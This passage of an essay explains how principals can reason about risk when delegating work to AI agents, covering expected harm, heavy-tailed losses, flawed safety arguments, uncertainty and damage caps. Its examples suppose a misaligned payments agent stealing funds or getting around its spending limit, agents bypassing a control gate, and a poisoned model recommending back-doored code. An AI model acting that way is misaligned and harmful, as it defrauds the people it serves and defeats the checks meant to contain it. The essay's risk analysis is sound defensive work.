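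## When neither probability nor damage is known

A principal who doesn't know whether an agent is misaligned is unsure of both the probability of harm and the damage. Suppose a company lets an agent make its payments and thinks the agent is equally likely to be well-behaved or misaligned. A well-behaved agent would have a small monthly chance of making a cheap mistake, while a misaligned one would have a larger chance of committing an expensive theft.

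| Hypothesis | Probability | Damage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved | 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 |
| Misaligned | 2% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Average | 1.05% | $1,005,000 | $20,005 |

Someone who estimates the probability and the damage separately, then multiplies the two averages, gets about $10,550. The true expected harm is $20,005, almost twice as much. The difference is the *covariance* of probability and damage, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

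E[p × d] = E[p] × E[d] + Cov(p, d)

Under each hypothesis, the probability differs from its average by 0.95 percentage points and the damage differs from its average by $995,000, in the same direction. The covariance is therefore 0.0095 × $995,000, or about $9,450.

The code deployer had a similar problem in busy months, when bugs were both more likely and more expensive, but its monthly records could show the pattern. The payments agent is either well-behaved or misaligned the whole time, so probability and damage are linked only through the company's uncertainty about which it is.

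Multiplying the averages can also overstate the expected harm when the more probable loss is the smaller one. If one hypothesis gives a 2% chance of losing $10,000 and an equally likely one gives a 0.1% chance of losing $2 million, the expected harm is $1,100, but multiplying the average probability by the average damage gives about $10,550.

As with the deployer, a single row gives the right answer only if it holds the average damage when harm occurs. A harmful event is twenty times more likely if the agent is misaligned, so after one occurs, the chance of misalignment is about 95%. The damage entry should be about $1.9 million instead of $1 million. The most general version of Kaplan and Garrick's definition allows for this by using a joint distribution over frequency and damage instead of a separate one for each.

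### Losses with no stable average

The payments example at least has a known worst case. For many kinds of loss, the average depends mostly on disasters larger than any on record. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, review losses that follow a power law, the simplest form of which is:

P(loss > x) = (θ / x)^α, for x of at least θ

Here θ is the smallest loss and α is the *tail index*. The lower α is, the more common very large losses are. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite.

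Several kinds of loss that delegates cause appear to be in this range. Chen and Wang cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.65 for detected fraud in firms. In data on banks' operational losses, the index was below 1 in six of eight lines of business, though only two of those results were statistically significant.

Real losses can't be infinite, because the world contains a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang accept this, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better. The average is a problem in practice because it depends on the ceiling, the largest possible loss. The next table assumes a smallest loss of $10,000 and counts any loss above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling.

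| Ceiling on any one loss | Average loss, α = 2 | Average loss, α = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $19,000 | $45,000 |
| $1 million | $19,900 | $125,000 |
| $10 million | $19,990 | $302,000 |
| $100 million | $19,999 | $699,000 |
| $1 billion | $20,000 | $1,588,000 |

The ceiling barely changes the average loss when the index is 2, but when the index is 0.65, each tenfold increase in the ceiling at least doubles the average, even though half of all losses are below $29,000. A company with a few dozen recorded incidents would probably calculate an average that is much too low, and that average would tend to rise as the company recorded more incidents.

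Estimating the index is difficult too. The Hill method, a standard technique that Chen and Wang describe, uses only the largest losses, typically the top 1–5%. It averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest loss in that group, then takes the reciprocal. If a company's four largest losses are $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $8 million, the estimate is 0.96, which implies an infinite average loss. If the largest had been $4 million, the estimate would be 1.15, which implies a finite average loss. A single incident can therefore change the conclusion, even though the company would need 80 to 400 recorded losses for these four to be the top 1–5%.

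Conditional value-at-risk is also infinite when the average is. Value-at-risk remains finite, but it can be higher when work is spread over several delegates, and with tails this heavy, spreading the work may be a mistake. Suppose a company splits a job equally between two independent delegates, which halves the size of each delegate's losses. With a tail index of 2, the chance that a given half causes some very large loss is 25% of what it was for the whole job, so the chance for the two together is 50%. With an index of 0.65, it is 64% for each half and 127% for the two together, so splitting the job makes a very large loss more likely.

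*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) therefore advises holding only one risk of this kind, but adds that the practical relevance of infinite-mean models is still under discussion. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) has the same result and a similar caveat. If losses have a ceiling, splitting also makes the very worst outcomes less likely, because both halves would have to reach their maximum at the same time. The result gives good reason to doubt that splitting work always reduces risk, but only weak support for giving everything to one delegate.

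### When the analysis itself is wrong

A very small probability usually comes from an argument instead of a record, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

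P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an engineer calculates that an agent has a one-in-a-million chance each year of bypassing its payment controls. A bypass would cost $10 million. The calculation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, in which case the yearly chance of a bypass is 1%. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, so the total chance is about eleven in a million. Expected harm rises from $10 a year to about $110, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the engineer is wrong.

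The 1% matters as much as the one in a thousand, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If the chance of a bypass were one in a million even with the flaw, the total wouldn't change. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same idea to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. It suggests a chance of one in ten or one in a hundred that the safety assessment is wrong, and treats this as most of the upper bound on the risk. The risk would be that high only if every error meant disaster.

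Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds:

- The background theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody knew that radioactive decay was heating it.
- The theory may be right but the model incomplete. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
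- The arithmetic may be wrong. Hospitals, where mistakes can kill, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations.

Gooen's $671 total for the research assistant, which left out the $1,000 row for buggy code, was an error of the third kind.

An argument with more steps has more chances to contain an error. A safety analysis of another accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, put the yearly risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion. Ord and colleagues counted about thirty steps in the argument. If each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the two-in-a-billion bound.

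The analysis did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument after the accelerator had been running for five years. They estimated the risk at below one in a trillion, so the original conclusion still held.

One objection is that an unknown flaw could just as easily make the true risk lower. Ord and colleagues reply that this is possible in general, but an estimate close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. For the same reason, the correction hardly matters for common harms. If a clerk has an estimated 10% chance of making a mistake, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is flawed makes little difference.

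The most useful remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two teams that rely on the same test data don't provide this protection, and neither do two verifiers with the same blind spot, because both can fail for the same reason.

An escrow has the same weakness. The proof that total risk stays within the budget assumes that the gate works. If a company sets a budget of one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bug that lets agents bypass the gate, most of the risk may lie outside the budget.

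### Harm modes that nobody listed

An especially common modelling error is to leave out a harm mode, such as coding agents disabling each other's accounts. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an NRC analysis of nuclear accidents, said they couldn't trust it because no finite list covers everything that could go wrong. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the list for every alternative to building reactors is incomplete too, so the objection can't settle which option is best. They suggested ending the list with a row for everything else, to which an analyst can at least assign a rough probability.

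One proposal is to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and to count the experience of all similar plants. By the same method, a company that had no prior opinion about the rate of new kinds of disaster, and has used agents for two years without one, would put the chance of one next year at 1/(2 + 2), or 25%. If a hundred similar companies had the same record, their combined 200 years would lower the figure to 1/202, or about 0.5%. But the result depends on which companies count as similar, and experience with last year's agents may not apply to this year's.

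The company could also estimate the chance that its next incident will be of a new kind. Under a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, this chance is roughly the share of past incidents whose kind has occurred only once. If a log contains 40 incidents and six are the only one of their kind, the chance is about 15%.

Neither method gives the damage. The log may show that 15% of incidents will be surprises, but not whether the next surprise will cost $500 or close the company. Because the damage is unknown, there is no number for the final row to add to the expected-harm sum.

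Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, concludes that rules based on risk management can't prevent unforeseeable harms, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for specific uses to general ones. However, a principal can prevent some harms without foreseeing them. For example, an agent without internet access can't attack an outside website, even if nobody considered that risk.

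### Losses that end the game

Expected harm is an average over many years or many companies, but most owners have only one company. Suppose a delegate has a 90% chance each year of increasing a company's capital by 50% and a 10% chance of wiping it out. Capital then grows by 35% a year on average.

If a thousand companies each used such a delegate for twenty years, their average capital would be about 400 times what they started with. But about 878 of them would be bankrupt. The average is high only because the other 122 would have about 3,300 times their original capital.

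The average is correct, and an investor with a small stake in all thousand companies might be happy with it. But an owner who has everything in one company can't collect the average. Counting lost future profits as damage helps, but most owners still end up with nothing.

A limit on the probability of ruin is more direct, but it must cover the whole period. A 1% yearly chance of bankruptcy becomes 39% over fifty years. To keep the fifty-year chance at 5%, the yearly chance has to be about 0.1%.

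Ruin is also hard to estimate from experience. A company that is still in business has no bankrupting loss in its own records, however much risk it took. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same gap in the accelerator analysis.

For the largest risks, Ord and colleagues treat expected harm as only a minimum measure of how bad a risk is. People disagree about how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves, but a chance p of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive is at least as bad as 6.5 billion × p certain deaths. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flawed safety argument were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no good argument for a figure that low and asked for more analysis.

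### Risk and uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, called measurable uncertainty *risk* and kept the word *uncertainty* for the kind that nobody can measure. He observed that a business that knows every possible outcome and its probability can turn its losses into a fixed cost by spreading them over many ventures. A bank with thousands of cheque-signers and reliable figures could treat losses of $110 a year per signer as an expense, like rent. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, gives the example of people who can list the bad outcomes of a decision but know little or nothing about the probability of each.

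In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight also wrote that running a business consists mainly of choosing other people to run parts of it, so business judgement at every level of the hierarchy is chiefly judgement of people. On that view, the hardest probabilities to measure are often those about delegates.

Knight's distinction was controversial because people who lack statistics still seem to act on degrees of belief. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) devised an experiment in which many of them do not act this way. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A player chooses an urn and wins $100 for drawing the right colour.

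Most people prefer the known urn when the winning colour is red, which suggests they think the chance of red in the other urn is below 50%. But they also prefer the known urn when the winning colour is black, which suggests they think the chance of black in the other urn is below 50% too. The two chances must add up to 100%, so no probability fits both choices.

In Ellsberg's terms, information has high *ambiguity* when it is scarce, unreliable or contradictory, as with an unfamiliar opponent's tactics. Some people changed their choices when they saw the inconsistency, but others kept them after careful thought. Ellsberg reported that the second group included Leonard Savage, the statistician whose rules of rational choice they were breaking.

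### A limit that needs no probability

Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* (August 2026) applies the urns to AI and cyber insurance. As a reinsurer, Gen Re insures other insurers, so it has a commercial interest in limits on what they pay.

Its invented example is an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies. Each costs $15,000 a year on average and pays up to $2 million. About 2% of customers make an ordinary claim each year, at an average cost of $250,000, so the insurer can expect to pay $50 million in ordinary claims out of $150 million in annual premiums.

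Now suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone has poisoned its underlying model so that it recommends code with a back door. No insurer has a record of such an event, so Gen Re considers its probability impossible to estimate. The insurer can still easily calculate the maximum payout, because if the back door affects all of these customers, it owes up to 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion.

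Gen Re's solution is a *sub-limit*, a lower maximum for one type of loss. With a sub-limit of $100,000 per policy for losses from a shared software source, the same event costs at most $400 million. Adding the $50 million in ordinary claims brings the total to at most $450 million, three times the yearly premium, which is around the level at which many reinsurance contracts stop paying.

The bound holds for any probability, but whether to sell the policies still depends on how likely the event is. Leaving aside expenses, the insurer has $100 million a year left after ordinary claims. It makes money on average if the yearly chance of the event is below 25% with the sub-limit, or below 1.25% without it. A rough judgement is good enough with the sub-limit, because most people could say with some confidence that the true figure is below 25%, while far fewer could defend the claim that it is below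 1.25%.

The sub-limit does not reduce the damage, however. If each customer loses $2 million, the total is still $8 billion, and the customers bear $7.6 billion of it instead of the insurer. This makes using the coding assistant riskier for a customer. A principal who wants to cap the damage has to limit what the delegate can do, for example by keeping its code away from systems that hold customer data.

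### Choosing without a single probability

In a variant of the payments agent example, the company no longer puts the probability of misalignment at 50%, and its advisers' estimates range from 30% to 80%. Giving the agent full control of payments would be worth $30,000 a month before any losses. The company could instead cap the possible loss at $200,000, but staff would then have to handle the large payments, and the agent's work would be worth only $10,000 a month.

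| Monthly value after expected harm | Well-behaved | Misaligned | At 50% | Lowest between 30% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | $29,990 | −$10,000 | $9,995 | −$2,002 |
| Loss capped at $200,000 | $9,990 | $6,000 | $7,995 | $6,798 |
| No delegation | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The simplest response is to calculate a range. Full control has an expected harm of about $12,000 to $32,000 a month. A budget of $35,000 would allow it and a budget of $10,000 would not, even though nobody knows the right probability. A budget of $20,000 falls inside the range, so the company needs either more information or another rule.

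*Maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989, is the best-known rule of this kind. For each option, the company finds the lowest expected value over all the probabilities it considers reasonable, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Here that is the cap, whose lowest expected value is $6,798. The rule also explains the choices in Ellsberg's experiment. If the unknown urn could contain anything from no red balls to 100, the lowest expected winnings from a bet on either colour are zero, compared with $50 for the known urn.

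The answer depends heavily on which probabilities count as reasonable. If the advisers' range were 10% to 40%, the lowest value of full control would be about $14,000, compared with $8,400 for the cap, so the company would choose full control. One very pessimistic adviser can therefore decide the outcome. If the range runs from 0% to 100%, the company is planning for the worst case and would reject any delegate that could do more harm than good.

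Ellsberg proposed a compromise that gives some weight to the best estimate:

score = ρ × (value at the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest reasonable value)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the decision-maker's confidence in the estimate. With a best estimate of 50%, the company should choose full control only if its confidence is above about 0.81. Ellsberg noted that his rule tends to favour familiar arrangements, because people know more about the risks of those arrangements. An employee with a well-documented error rate would have an advantage over a new AI agent, even if the best estimate for the agent was better.

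### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who use probabilities to express degrees of belief, object that nobody can avoid using a probability. In the table, the cap is better on average than full control only if the chance of misalignment is above about 56%. A company that picks the cap is therefore acting as if the chance is that high, whether or not it names a number. It may as well state the number so that others can challenge it.

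Kaplan and Garrick take this view. When people say they have too little data to use probability, Kaplan and Garrick answer that without enough data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, in *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* (2014), show how to fit Kaplan and Garrick's definition into standard decision theory. The analyst assigns probabilities to the possible models of the world, as the company did with its two hypotheses, and averages over them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risk of AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, adds that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

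Ellsberg's experiment shows that the argument works for a single choice but not always for several. The company that chose the cap might also refuse an even-money bet that the agent is misaligned, which suggests it thinks the chance is below 50%. Like the choices between the urns, these two decisions don't fit any single probability.

Ellsberg imagines a Bayesian objecting that the estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. Ellsberg's cautious decision-maker replies that he knows how little the estimate is based on, and wants to know how much he could reasonably expect to lose.

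In the urn experiment, the Bayesian has a good argument against avoiding the unknown urn. Ellsberg mentions a variation by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in which players could toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which makes their chance of winning exactly 50% whatever the urn contains. The company can't use this argument, because it loses money if the agent is misaligned and can't place an equal bet on the other side. Tossing a coin would only decide whether it takes the risk.

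The Bayesian approach has its own problem, which philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. If a principal has to multiply every claimed damage by some probability, a large enough claim could rule out almost anything, even if its probability is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster people have proposed are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues argue more generally that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. Their argument doesn't resolve the harder cases, in which a mechanism exists but nobody can say whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

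### The price of a damage cap

A damage cap makes many of these disputes less important. With losses capped at $1 million, the average cyber loss in the power-law example is $125,000 instead of a figure that nobody can determine. The cap also limits kinds of harm that nobody listed, if the damage has to pass through whatever the cap controls. If the cap is well below the company's reserves, no single failure can cause bankruptcy, though several might.

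Its main weakness is that it only covers dependencies that someone has identified. Gen Re says its bound is only "as complete as the map" of which customers rely on which provider. If another 3,000 of the insurer's customers use a differently named product built on the same poisoned model, the event costs $700 million instead of $400 million. If all 10,000 customers are exposed, it costs $1 billion, or 667% of the yearly premium.

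Even the $1 billion depends on the wording of the contract. Under one industry model clause, an event is widespread if it affects at least five outside computer systems, but each insurer can change that number. If a court decided that the back door caused 4,000 separate incidents instead of one widespread event, the ordinary $2 million limits could apply. The sub-limit also applies separately to each event, so two poisoned models in one year could cost twice as much.

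Technical caps can fail in similar ways. A $200,000 limit on an agent's bank account doesn't cover a contract that the agent signs by email, or payments that another agent makes on its instructions. The cap itself can also be flawed. If the misaligned agent has a 1% chance of getting around the limit and taking the full $2 million, the expected harm under that hypothesis rises from $4,000 to $4,360 a month. The increase is small only because the company knows that the worst loss is $2 million. With a heavy-tailed loss, a 1% chance that the cap fails could account for most of the expected harm.

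A cap can also cost more than the harm it prevents. If the payments agent is well-behaved, the $200,000 limit costs the company $20,000 a month in lost work. If the chance of misalignment is 50%, the limit lowers the average value by only $2,000 a month, which may be a reasonable price for avoiding a large theft. If the chance is 5%, the limit lowers the average value by $18,200 a month.
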